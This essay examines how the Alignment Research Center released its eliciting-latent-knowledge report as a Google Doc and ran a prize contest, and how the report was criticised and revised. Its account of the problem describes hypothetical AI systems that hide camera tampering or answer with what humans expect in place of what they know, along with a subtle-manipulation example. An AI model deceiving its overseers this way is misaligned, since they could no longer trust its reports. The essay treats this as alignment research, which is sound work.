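# Publishing alignment research as an open-comment Google Doc: the Alignment Research Center's ELK report

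## What ARC released and how the format works

On 14 December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its first technical report. ARC is a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It published the report as a Google Doc, without prior journal or conference review. The report has about 250,000 characters and 114 footnotes. ARC linked to it in a short announcement on its website and on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

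Researchers who publish this way share a link to a document they can still edit, and readers respond in public. Nobody has to approve the work before it appears, and any checking is done afterward by readers who choose to do it.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, wrote the report with Mark Xu, also at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It addresses "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. In the announcement, ARC called ELK an open problem that it believed was central to alignment. It described its contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard, and mentioned that it was hiring.

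ARC invited questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused", and hoped that people would come to understand the research well enough to start doing it themselves. It did not ask for corrections or for opinions on whether the report was right.

### The problem and the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a toy example called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The controls are too complicated for people, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

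A doctored camera can show a safe diamond even when the diamond isn't safe. Some action sequences are too intricate for a person to follow, so the person can judge only by the footage. But if the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its internal computation must represent the doctoring somewhere. In that sense the model "knows" about the doctoring, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a way to get the model to report it.

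An obvious first attempt is to give the model a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where humans are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly on hard ones.

Two different reporters would pass that training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and answers accordingly. In easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If the diamond is gone but the camera has been doctored well enough to hide this, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. If the human labellers made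 mistakes, the human simulator would copy those mistakes and so score higher than the direct translator.

The whole report proceeds by exchanges like this one, framed as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker looks for a counterexample, meaning a situation someone can describe in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder may object that the situation is implausible, and the breaker may have to fill in details. If the counterexample survives, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker needs a new counterexample.

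In the report's next round, the builder suggests that a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, so the strategy handles the first counterexample. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

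Christiano and colleagues count a round as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The situation does not have to be likely. ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case, so one coherent failure is enough to reject a proposal. The later rounds end in what ARC calls an ontology mismatch, where the predictor describes the world in terms that do not correspond to human concepts like "diamond", and a person inspecting the model would not know where to look.

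Outsiders can contribute to a report like this unusually easily, because a contribution is a paragraph or two of argument, whereas adding much to an experimental paper often takes data and computing power. A reader can act as builder by proposing a new strategy or as breaker by proposing a new test case, and ARC allows rough ideas as long as someone could make them precise on request. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the post that opened a prize contest a few weeks later, ARC wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had commented on the report before release, entered the contest and presented it to a general audience as the "ELK game" in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*.

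Readers took up the roles in the comments under ARC's announcement on LessWrong. One proposed a way to measure the distance between the machine's picture of the world and the human's, so that unfamiliar states would raise a warning. Another replied with the example of a vault whose camera someone had connected to a simulation of exactly what the human expects to see. The proposed measure would place that state at distance zero from the real thing. The proposer thanked the other commenter for playing "breaker" and conceded the point about distance, but argued that the system would have little incentive to reach such a state.

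Anyone could play the game, but it had no neutral referee. The ELK report says its authors rarely need full precision before they feel they know which side will win, and ARC awarded the contest prizes at its own discretion.

### Access levels and channels

The owner of a Google Doc can grant three levels of access, to named people or to anyone with the link. A viewer can read the text. A commenter can also attach a comment to a highlighted passage, or suggest a change that takes effect only if an editor accepts it. An editor can rewrite the text directly. An *open-comment document* lets anyone with the link comment but not edit.

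A margin comment sits beside the words it concerns, so it works well for pointing out a wrong symbol or an unclear sentence. Margin comments make a poor archive because they disappear from the margin when someone marks them as resolved, and the authors can rewrite the passages that prompted them.

A *linkpost* is a short forum post that links to a text hosted elsewhere and has its own comment thread. Each comment shows a name and a date, and stays in place when the document changes. The comments aren't attached to specific passages, so a reader who wants to discuss one sentence has to quote it or give a page number. Neither these comments nor those in the Google Doc are *peer review*, in which an editor picks experts to assess a work and then decides whether to publish it.

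ARC did not specify in its announcement whether readers could comment on the ELK report. It called the report "a google document" and directed questions to the two forums. The text is still readable on Google Docs, and a PDF export was available in October 2025, so the public can at least view it. No reader comments appear in the opening sections or closing footnotes, but this is weak evidence that commenting was closed, because an exported copy can leave comments out.

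The places where readers posted small corrections are better evidence of whether the Google Doc allowed comments. In the LessWrong thread under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader asked whether a sentence on page 42 had named the human simulator where it meant the direct translator. Another reported a possible error in footnote 99, and a third posted a batch of reading notes with page and footnote numbers. Such notes would normally go in a document's margins, so commenting there may have been disabled. It may also have been enabled, and these readers may have wanted an answer that others could see or been following ARC's request to ask clarifying questions in the thread. Either way, the documented release is a public Google Doc discussed on a forum, and "open-comment" describes it only in that looser sense unless there is evidence that readers could comment on the document itself.

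Of the three ways readers could have reached the authors, the forum thread has left the most discussion that an outsider can check, and the Google Doc's margins have left none. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share the thread. Anyone can register and comment on LessWrong, but only approved members can participate on the Alignment Forum. The LessWrong page shows 91 comments, and Cotra and Xu replied there under their own names. The contest post later got its own thread, which passed a hundred comments.

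The third channel was email and contest submissions. People could email ARC a rough outline and get some feedback if time allowed. For a full entry, they copied a Google Docs template, wrote their proposal in it and shared it with ARC, which asked for comment access in case it had questions for the entrant. Margin comments did have a stated use here, but it was for ARC to comment on readers' documents.

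Most of that correspondence stayed private. Entrants gave ARC permission to post their ideas with attribution, but ARC said in *ELK prize results* (2022) that it would not post all the submissions, and it encouraged people to publish their own. Some of the correspondence did become public. One participant sent ARC two "stub" proposals, heard that the existing counterexamples probably covered them, and then posted both in the contest thread so that ARC could explain why in public.

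### ARC's releases by format

ARC does not seem to have regularly released research as Google Docs. Its next publications on ELK were blog posts. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restated ideas from four people and gave one or two counterexamples to each. The blog index then lists the contest announcement, a post on the first round of winners and the final results, all from early 2022. The contest announcement ends with links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for comments, so ARC continued to take comments on the forums, but without a Google Doc.

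ARC's next major technical release was the paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence", which it posted in November 2022 on arXiv, a preprint server that screens submissions but does not referee them. The paper examines how to make rigorous the informal mathematical habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this question as central to its approach to ELK.

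Some later work did go through peer review. "Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" appeared at ITCS 2025, a theoretical computer science conference, and "Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models" appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Both had been on arXiv since 2024.

ARC kept using posts for research updates and statements of direction. It published "Competing with sampling" on its blog in 2025. In 2026 a researcher published "A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research" on the Alignment Forum, and the news aggregator Pulse Augur picked it up. Christiano also used a forum post, *Returning to ARC* (2026), to announce that he was back as executive director and to set out the current agenda of finding mechanistic explanations for how neural networks behave. Readers left critical comments under the post.

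Among these releases, only the ELK report came out as a Google Doc. ARC gave no reason for the choice in its announcement or in the contest rules. A Google Doc makes it easy to fix mistakes and to link between sections, which the report does often, but an ordinary web page can do both.

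## Preparing the document and opening it to readers

A document like the ELK report usually starts as a private draft. The authors invite comments from a few people, revise the text, and then open it to everyone. Careful authors also save a fixed copy on the day of release. Authors could also skip the private round and rely on public readers to find problems.

### The private round

On 12 January 2019 Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, asked the site's readers why so much discussion of AI safety was happening in private Google Docs. Drafts he had been invited to read quickly drew long discussions, and his impression was that they often had ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never wrote on public forums. Some of the discussion was about typos, but much of it was substantive, and many of the arguments were never made public because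 the draft's author disagreed with them or had no room for them.

Several answers were about the downsides of being wrong in public. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, wrote that when someone makes a rough remark in an open thread, critics can seize on a side point. The person then either spends a lot of time on an argument that has little to do with the original idea or stays silent and appears to be dodging. Lukas Gloor wrote that polishing a comment took three to five times as long as writing a rough one, and that the extra time often took away the motivation to comment.

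Raemon also credited the software. Reviewers can comment and suggest wording in the document, and the second draft takes shape during the discussion. A blogger has to set aside time to turn a comment thread into a new draft, then wait to find out whether it addresses the complaints.

Another user, Thrasymachus, defended private drafts from the author's point of view. Authors usually know who can improve a piece, and showing it to everyone probably lowers the average quality of the feedback. Authors who send someone a draft also implicitly promise to take that person's criticism seriously, which they don't owe to every commenter on a public post. And if a friend catches an embarrassing mistake in private, it stays out of the public record.

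Thrasymachus thought reviewers could rework their private comments and post them, so the lost comments weren't the main problem. Someone replied that in practice people don't do this. Thrasymachus worried more about people who never get into one of these networks, and suggested that members look out for good comments by outsiders and invite the people who wrote them next time. But one participant found this made commenting on drafts stressful, because a dumb comment might mean no more invitations. The same person had seen a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for access. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had felt something similar, though not strongly.

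In *Comment, Don't Message* (2019), Jeff Kaufman argues for public replies to his blog posts because other readers can follow the exchange, search engines can find it, and he can link to it when the same question comes up again.

When the authors open a private draft to everyone, newcomers no longer need an invitation, but only some of the draft's advantages remain. If the authors allow comments, strangers can still comment beside the relevant sentence and suggest wording. The authors no longer choose their critics, though, and can't promise all of them a serious answer. Commenters lose the small, friendly audience that made rough remarks safe. Nobody feels personally asked to contribute either, although the authors can partly fix that by emailing the link to particular people.

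This is a good reason to do both, in that order. Authors who skip the private round are likely to get a public thread full of questions about what their terms mean. If the private reviewers are all like-minded, the first outsider to read the document is likely to raise a basic objection that none of them thought of.

The authors also have to decide whether reviewers should see each other's comments. GCFGlobal's tutorial *Google Docs* says that anyone with permission to comment on a document can read and answer existing comments. A shared copy lets reviewers build on each other's points, but later reviewers read the earlier objections before forming their own. Separate copies keep the reviews independent but give the authors more work. As a compromise, Raemon mentioned sending the draft to different groups in turn. If all the comments focus on the first reviewer's complaint, the authors probably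 needed separate copies.

### What happened to the ELK report before release

ARC thanked Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman "and especially Holden Karnofsky" for discussions and comments. Karnofsky wrote in the forum thread that he had read an earlier draft and had a lot of clarifying questions, which the public version addressed. He then asked there about ARC's apparent view that most of the builder's proposals would help on balance, even though each fails in some possible world.

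The earlier questions remain private, so outsiders can't compare them with ARC's changes. Karnofsky had also co-founded the organisation where Cotra worked. A colleague can be very good at finding unclear passages, but his approval is weaker evidence that the argument would convince a stranger.

Christiano and colleagues had considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification". Ontology identification was already the name for the problem of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had been interested in it long before ARC. After talking to other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI, Christiano and colleagues decided that their focus was different enough to justify a new term, and they wanted one that would mean more to people who think mainly about machine learning. In the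 footnote explaining this choice, they also gave an argument against it: ELK is so broad that solving it probably requires solving many other difficulties, so the older, narrower problem might be more productive to work on.

The new name caught on, and LessWrong now has a tag for posts about ELK. The name may also have made the problem look newer than it was. A reviewer who praised the report on LessWrong thought the broad audience didn't fully appreciate how old the problem is, even though the report said in an appendix that MIRI's researchers deserved "significant epistemic credit".

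Christiano and colleagues also cut some of the examples. In the public version, both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. An earlier version covered a much broader range, including deduction in propositional logic. They explain in a footnote that, as far as they could tell, none of the other examples changed the situation qualitatively. They don't mention whether a reviewer suggested the cut.

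ARC cut examples from the report that readers could have used to check its claim, though a report this long could certainly use some cuts. One reader in the forum thread called the idea that humans reason with Bayes nets a crucial premise and asked why it was a reasonable model. Another, who had only skimmed the report, thought ARC was planning experiments with Bayes nets and human operators, and recommended some software. ARC could have moved the extra examples to a linked file for readers who doubted the simplification.

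Some flaws remained after the revision. Footnote 76, for example, stops mid-sentence after the words "a proposal designed". A final read by someone new to the text might have caught this.

### Opening the document

Before changing the sharing settings, the authors should copy the text into a new file without the comments. Otherwise, anyone who can comment on the public document can also read the reviewers' private comments. Resolving those comments doesn't help much, because it only closes them. Google's *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions* explains how to find and reopen closed comments. The authors should keep the old file, which may be the only record of the private review.

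They also need to decide how finished the document should look and how widely they want it to circulate. Ajeya Cotra faced this choice before the ELK report, when she posted a draft report in 2020 on when "transformative" AI might arrive. She defined transformative AI roughly as AI that pushes economic growth to 30% a year. She shared the draft as a Google Drive folder that included a quantitative model written in Python. She had written most of the text before July and hadn't fully incorporated later feedback.

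Many of Cotra's estimates were still changing, so she asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She said the conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and the report might contain errors.

Cotra gave another reason later, when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether she was reluctant to publish such work broadly. Some people she had consulted, though not her manager or Open Philanthropy as an institution, worried that wide publication could encourage more work on AI capabilities. Cotra wasn't convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits of helping people understand what to expect and finding out whether her views were wrong. But she respected their judgment, so she posted the draft on LessWrong and avoided steps that could spread it much further. The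 two reasons are compatible, but someone who had read only the announcement would have thought she made the request because the work was unfinished.

Cotra had no way to enforce the request, since anyone could pass on the link. People also relied on the report despite the word "draft", and the reader who asked the question called it a "go-to reference". The limited release also reduced the criticism it received, and authors who ask readers not to spread a document can learn very little from outside experts' silence. Cotra wrote that she hadn't engaged much with people outside the effective altruism and AI alignment communities, and she planned to seek their feedback as a separate project.

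ARC made no such request about the ELK report. It called the document a technical report, not a draft, and used the announcement to recruit. Careless sharing was also less of a risk, because the report mainly presented a problem and a list of failed solutions, and had no headline date that people could repeat without the caveats.

A draft label makes sense when the main figures are likely to change. If readers keep quoting those figures as findings, the label isn't prominent enough. Authors can also mistakenly release a document as finished, then answer every objection by saying they are still working on that part.

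The announcement should also tell readers where to comment. Another user later copied Cotra's announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum with her permission, and warned that she might not check the comments there. The copy has no comments. ARC avoided this problem by naming the two forums in its announcement. Google Docs doesn't solve it for authors. One of its creators writes in *the problem with google docs* that the software lets people edit a document together but leaves them to organise the conversation around it.

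### Keeping a record

The authors can keep editing the document after its release, but the public can't see what they change, because Google Docs shows a file's version history only to people with permission to edit it, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*. To make the history public, the authors would have to let anyone edit the document. Google also warns on that page that it occasionally merges revisions, so even the authors may be unable to recover the exact text from a particular day.

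Comments are only a little safer than the text. Resolved comments stay in the comment history, and Google (2021) added a filter for finding them. But deleting a comment removes the whole thread beneath it and leaves nothing in the history, as Online Tech Tips' *Add and Resolve Comments in Google Docs* explains. Users can also edit their comments without leaving any sign of the change. If a document runs out of room for comments, Google tells users to continue in a copy without the resolved ones, which leaves them only in the old file.

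Other tools keep better records, but authors who switch may lose readers. In *Re: Pre-BoF documents and mailing lists* (2019), an email thread among internet standards developers, one participant pointed out that comments on GitHub, a site for hosting code and documents, don't "vanish" when someone resolves them. Another had noticed people discussing documents on GitHub without using the mailing list.

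A forecast in the ELK report shows why a fixed copy matters. In the introduction, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards "a clear sense of why the problem is hard". Anyone who wants to judge this forecast needs the exact wording, because a year spent finding better counterexamples could count as a success but would look like a failure if the forecast had mentioned only a solution.

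The forecast is the same in the Google Doc and the PDF export, and there is no sign that anyone altered it, but neither copy proves what the text was in December 2021. The forum thread provides a little evidence. When LessWrong featured the announcement, the person who selected it quoted a sentence from the paragraph just before the forecast, and that sentence matches the current text word for word. A PDF saved on the day of release would have shown the original wording of the whole report.

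Edits to a Google Doc also make it harder to cite. A link leads to the current text, but the date under the title stays "December 2021" unless someone changes it. Page and footnote numbers can shift too, so if ARC adds a few paragraphs and a footnote near the beginning, the corrections that readers posted by page and footnote will point to the wrong places. It is safer to quote a few words, name the section and give the date of reading, along with a link to a fixed copy if there is one.

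If the owner deletes the file or restricts access to it, every link to the report will fail, including the one in ARC's announcement. Links inside the document can also fail. Footnote 93 cites earlier work as "this followup", without a title, so a reader with a printout or a broken link can't tell which work is meant. Including the author, title and year would fix this.

The easiest snapshot is a dated PDF on the authors' website, but they could replace it later without anyone noticing. A copy on arXiv is better evidence because arXiv keeps every version with its own number and date, but posting there takes more work and arXiv may decline the submission. Neither saves the margin comments unless the authors export them separately.

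### A procedure for opening and archiving

1. Send the private draft to people who know the subject and to at least one person outside the authors' circle. Tell them who will see their comments.
2. Revise the text and keep a short list of the main changes. Move useful material that no longer fits into a linked file.
3. Copy the text into a new file without the comments, and keep the old file.
4. Write out the titles of linked works, then put a date and version number on the first page.
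5. Save a PDF and deposit it somewhere that keeps old versions.
6. Set the new file so that anyone with the link can view it or comment on it. Test the link in a browser that isn't signed in to the authors' account.
7. Announce the release with links to both the live document and the fixed copy. State whether it is a draft and where readers should comment.
8. After any change to a claim, number or argument, add a dated note at the top and save a new version. Export the margin comments before deleting any or moving to a new file.

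## Getting criticism and answering it

Most of the criticism of the ELK report that outsiders can still read is in two LessWrong threads, one under ARC's announcement and the other under the prize contest, which ARC opened about three weeks later. The contest also drew 197 written proposals, which entrants sent to ARC privately.

### Exchanges under the announcement

Scott Viteri, a reader, posted an attempt to state the ELK problem formally. After reading it, David Dalrymple proposed the distance measure described earlier, and Christiano answered with the simulated camera feed.

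In the real situation, the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake. The human believes the diamond is on its pedestal, and afterwards sees exactly what they would have seen if it were. A measure that relies on what the human expects to see will therefore match the two situations and find no distance between them. In footnote 113, Christiano and colleagues make the same objection to matching two models by "bisimulation", meaning by whether they change in step. The footnote may have been in the report from the start, or they may have added it after the exchange. Outsiders can't tell without a copy from December 2021.

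When ARC opened the contest, it retroactively awarded Dalrymple $5,000, gave smaller prizes to three other people, and added counterexamples that covered their proposals. Its list of counterexamples for new entrants includes a vault where a convincing simulation has replaced both the camera and the actuators. In another, the early steps of the AI's tampering look nothing like tampering a human could detect, so entrants couldn't count on catching the AI before it finished tampering.

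Dalrymple then worked out how much of the prize Viteri should get. He estimated that without Viteri's comment he would have been about half as likely to have the idea. He then applied the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint reward that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri joins first, he adds nothing, because the proposal still needs Dalrymple. If he joins second, he raises the chance of the proposal from a half to one. The average is a quarter, so Dalrymple suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize, or $1,250, and he believed ARC did so.

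Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, called the human Bayes net a crucial premise and asked why it was reasonable. His question was fair, though part of the dispute that followed came from a misreading. Christiano and colleagues answer the objection that Bayes nets are unrealistic almost entirely with regard to the AI. They argue that a real AI would reason in a messier way, that a simple case still counts because nothing makes it impossible, and that messiness probably wouldn't make an honest reporter easier to train. For the human, they just assume a Bayes net. The only place they say they don't really expect the AI or the human to use one is footnote 80, in an appendix they describe as probably worth skipping for most readers.

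Wei Dai, who had asked in 2019 why so much discussion happened in private documents, misread the appendix on subtle manipulation and asked for a clarification. In that appendix, someone watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to a human, so the person can't catch the problem by asking the AI what happened.

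Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the versions of them who would have seen other adverts. The person wouldn't have cared much beforehand which advert they saw. Almost all the other versions would think the paperclip outcome is bad, which is a reason to distrust the version who likes it, even if nobody understands how the advert worked.

This is hard to follow in the ELK report, which rules out asking the AI anything about subtle manipulation and soon afterwards uses ELK to defend against it. The two statements are compatible because the AI only has to answer questions about what each version of the person would think. But if someone as experienced as Dai misread the appendix, other people probably did too, and most of them won't have written to say so.

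### Whether the comments changed the report

An answer in the thread doesn't help someone who opens the Google Doc from a link elsewhere, so the authors have to put it in the document as well. In May 2026 the report still had neither a clarification of the kind Dai wanted nor the fix Ngo suggested.

In 2023 a reader pointed out a slip in the appendix on what it means for a model to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. They then say these features aren't meant to be "necessary" for knowledge, because they can imagine a case that has all seven but where the model intuitively didn't know. Such a case shows that the features aren't sufficient. Showing that they aren't necessary would take a model that knew the answer but lacked one of them.

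The slip affects how the game works. If the criteria were sufficient, a breaker who satisfied all seven would have proved that the model knew better. But the rest of the paragraph makes clear that the authors want to let the builder keep arguing at that point. The current text still has "necessary".

The possible error in footnote 99 is also still there. The footnote is part of a proposed way to recognise a human simulator from the correlations in its answers. A human simulator would tend to report a negative correlation between camera tampering and actually saving the diamond. Christiano and colleagues claim that it will always report a larger negative correlation than the direct translator, provided the AI assigns a higher probability than the human does to the diamond looking safe.

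The reader who questioned this in the contest thread pointed out that the human simulator uses the predictor only for how likely the diamond is to look safe, and takes the rest from the human's own beliefs. So if the AI thought the two events almost never happened together, the direct translator could report the larger negative correlation, and the test would penalise the honest reporter.

The authors made one correction. A sentence on page 42 had named the human simulator by mistake, and it now says "direct translator". The old wording survives in the contest thread, where the reader who reported the mistake quoted it. The top of the report has no note of the change.

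One of the five requests led to a fix. This sample is small and excludes changes that nobody asked for in public. The page 42 mistake reversed the meaning of a sentence, and the authors could correct it without rethinking anything. The word "necessary" would have been just as easy to fix, but the reader reported it more than a year after the release, when the authors may have stopped watching the thread.

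Authors don't have to accept every suggestion. Addressing Ngo's question and Dai's misreading would have taken perhaps two sentences each, and ARC could reasonably have decided against either change. But outsiders can't tell whether ARC decided against a change or overlooked the comment. A linked page with one line for each substantive comment would solve this. Each line would give the objection, a link to the answer, and either the change or the reason for leaving the text alone.

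### How the contest worked

Karnofsky posted *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* on 5 January 2022, the week the contest opened. ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed training strategy. It listed nine features of a hard case, such as an AI whose model of the world is far larger than the human's. An entrant could earn $5,000 with a strategy that handled all the existing counterexamples. To earn $50,000, the strategy had to be one that ARC hadn't considered, and it had to either look promising enough or take a new idea to break.

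ARC offered intermediate amounts for promising ideas it already knew about, and for proposals that came with new counterexamples or clarified the problem in some other way. It included familiar ideas because it wanted to support people who were learning to work on ELK.

Entrants submitted their proposals as Google Docs, and any questions ARC asked in the margins aren't public. ARC said that if people emailed a rough outline first, it would try to tell them whether the idea qualified, might qualify if they fixed a particular issue, was unlikely to qualify, or was one ARC couldn't understand.

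If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could describe the idea in the contest thread, credit it and post a counterexample. Every later entry also had to handle that counterexample. This saved ARC from judging the same idea repeatedly and gave everyone a better account of the problem. It also made the contest harder as it went on, and late entrants had to keep up with the thread. One of them had last seen it at 66 comments and came back to find more than a hundred.

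ARC changed the contest rules more readily than it changed the report. At first it planned to judge entries until the end of January and said it might stop earlier. A reader replied that they were much more hesitant to enter because they could put in a lot of work and then find the contest closed. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February, but didn't say whether the complaint was the reason.

The contest also gave people a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. Under the rules, entrants could publish a proposal once the contest ended or ARC had posted a counterexample to it. One person asked whether they could stay eligible if they published a blog post immediately so that others could discuss the idea. Before there was any prize, Viteri had posted his formalisation where Dalrymple could read and build on it, but an entrant with $50,000 at stake might have waited. After the first round,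 Dalrymple wrote that he was looking forward to seeing the new proposals published, so that people could build on each other's ideas in the open.

The contest thread stayed public, and ARC encouraged people to ask questions there "no matter how 'dumb'". Many did, and apologised in advance. One "dumb question" was about the pseudocode in an appendix, where the reporter seemed to receive the question and some random noise but nothing from the predictor. Someone else asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if computing costs didn't matter. This was a question about how the problem is defined, because the report's counterexample to having AI teach humans everything it knows depends on cost.

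### What the prizes rewarded

In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January, and awarded $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000, and Viteri won $10,000. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the money went to eight people, but the list names only seven, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice. ARC would also have given Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

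ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a full prize, and 28% received some money. The full prizes averaged about $7,800. The four retroactive prizes, worth $11,000 together, seem to be on top of the $274,000, since two of them, for $3,000 and $2,000, fit neither category.

ARC awarded 32 prizes, none of them for $50,000. An entry could win even if ARC broke it, as long as ARC had to find a new counterexample to do so. The 32 prizes therefore don't represent 32 solutions, or even 32 strategies that ARC thought might work.

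ARC wrote the problem, kept the list of counterexamples and decided whether each entry got past them. Excluding Karnofsky kept a board member from profiting, but entrants who thought ARC's counterexample was wrong could still only argue with ARC. One prizewinner posted a rebuttal to ARC's argument against asking the AI what hypothetical extra sensors would show. Another participant kept insisting that ARC's objection didn't apply to their proposal, and apologised for writing so many comments.

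One exchange after the final results clarified what ARC would count as success. An entrant asked whether people could train many reporters and then pick out an honest one by inspection. The reply was that ARC would basically declare victory if a human could tell the direct translator from the other reporters, but that someone had to explain how.

The entrant had proposed giving all the reporters random inputs and looking for a small group that behaved differently. Direct translators should be rarer than human simulators, so the unusual ones would be more likely to be honest. Another reply was that there are exponentially many ways to alter a human simulator so that it behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs, and that each of these is more likely than the direct translator. A small, unusual group would therefore probably be another kind of human simulator. The entrant thought it over and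 called the approach "an interesting dead end".

Anyone can read that exchange and decide whether the objection works. Outsiders would need both the entry and ARC's response to judge the objections to most of the 197 proposals, and ARC didn't publish all the entries and responses.

The contest also did little to get the report itself checked. ARC paid people for strategies and new counterexamples, which they could produce without verifying the footnotes, so the 197 proposals shouldn't be counted as reviews. The reader who questioned footnote 99 wasn't submitting a proposal and had no obvious claim to a prize. If ARC had wanted corrections, it could have offered $100 for each confirmed error, at little cost compared with the contest's $274,000.

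ARC had promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the contest thread, but warned that it might run out of time if there were too many entries. Reading 197 proposals at half an hour each would take one person about two and a half working weeks, not counting thread replies or second readings.

Other people can answer some of the criticism. When a participant suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in human-compatible concepts, another commenter explained that this might produce a weaker predictor, and that developers who skipped the restriction would then outcompete those who used it. The commenter admitted to "not feeling fully solid" about the answer, which was useful because newcomers may not be able to tell which replies the authors endorse. Authors who rely on volunteers should check the thread now and then to confirm or correct their answers. They can also set an end date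 for questions, as ARC did when it invited them throughout December.

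## Judging how far the report has been reviewed

A journal editor chooses reviewers, expects them to read the whole paper, makes the authors respond, and decides whether to publish. Nobody did all of this for the ELK report, but some of it happened in other ways.

ARC chose who commented on the report before its release, but the people who criticized it afterwards were volunteers. Several of these volunteers, such as Ngo and Dai, knew the subject well. But there is no public sign that ARC asked an outside specialist to check the parts about Bayes nets, and specialists with no interest in AI alignment are unlikely to come across a LessWrong thread.

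It is harder to tell how much of the text anyone checked. The readers who reported mistakes on page 42 and in footnote 99 clearly read those passages closely, but other pages may have had dozens of careful readers or none. Referees also skim, but an editor can ask each one whether they checked the appendix.

ARC could leave a comment unanswered with little consequence, whereas an author who ignores a referee may lose the publication. Nobody outside ARC ever decided whether the report itself was good enough to publish, since ARC's prizes went to other people's ideas.

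Outsiders can, however, see more of the criticism of the ELK report than they can for many journal articles. At *Nature* in 2006, referees commented anonymously and confidentially (Campbell, 2006, *Report of Nature's peer review trial*), so readers knew that a published paper had passed review but not what the referees had doubted.

### The LessWrong reviews of January 2023

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users look back at posts at least a year old. In January 2023, three users reviewed ARC's announcement and the report it linked to.

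Akash Wasil wrote the most detailed review. He had taken part in the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and he valued seeing the builder and breaker at work. But he thought the report read like a paper with no introduction or discussion section. People around him kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor was supposed to come from, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too.

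Christiano answered some of these questions in later comments. Seven and nine months after the report came out, Nate Soares of MIRI published posts discussing whether ELK dealt with the core of alignment. Wasil thought this debate would have moved faster and involved more people if ARC had made its position clearer at the start.

He also found ARC's reasons for focusing on the worst case unconvincing. Ranking proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment seemed more natural to him than rejecting each one after a single counterexample. He wanted to know what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI in two years and still had no worst-case solution. Finally, he complained that the report was long and dense, and suggested a glossary, more real-world examples and fuller captions. He accepted that ARC might reasonably decide these changes weren't worth the time.

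Wasil guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly 500, had engaged with ELK. He remembered weekend retreats about it and people trading training strategies over lunch. These figures are one participant's estimate from a place where interest was probably unusually high, and "engaged" could mean anything from an evening's reading to a month's work.

Another reviewer, Vaniver, praised the report's exposition and considered it one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. He deliberately left the technical content out of his review because he had written about it elsewhere. Alex Altair called the report extremely thorough and well crafted, but said he gave up after the first few pages because they took so much effort. He wrote his review mainly because nobody else had written one yet.

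The three reviewers give favourable opinions of the report's presentation and influence, but none of them checks its arguments. One reviewer hadn't read most of the report.

A referee or editor would probably have caught some of the faults, although this is a guess. A copy editor would very likely have noticed the footnote that stops mid-sentence. Most editors would have asked for an introduction that places ELK within a larger plan, and a referee could easily have asked Ngo's question about why humans should reason with a Bayes net. It is less certain that a referee would have caught the possible error in footnote 99, since that would have meant reading that far and working through the correlations. Wasil's objection to the worst case is a disagreement about research strategy, so a referee might have got ARC to write a longer defence, but probably not to change its approach.

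### Reviews that Open Philanthropy asked for

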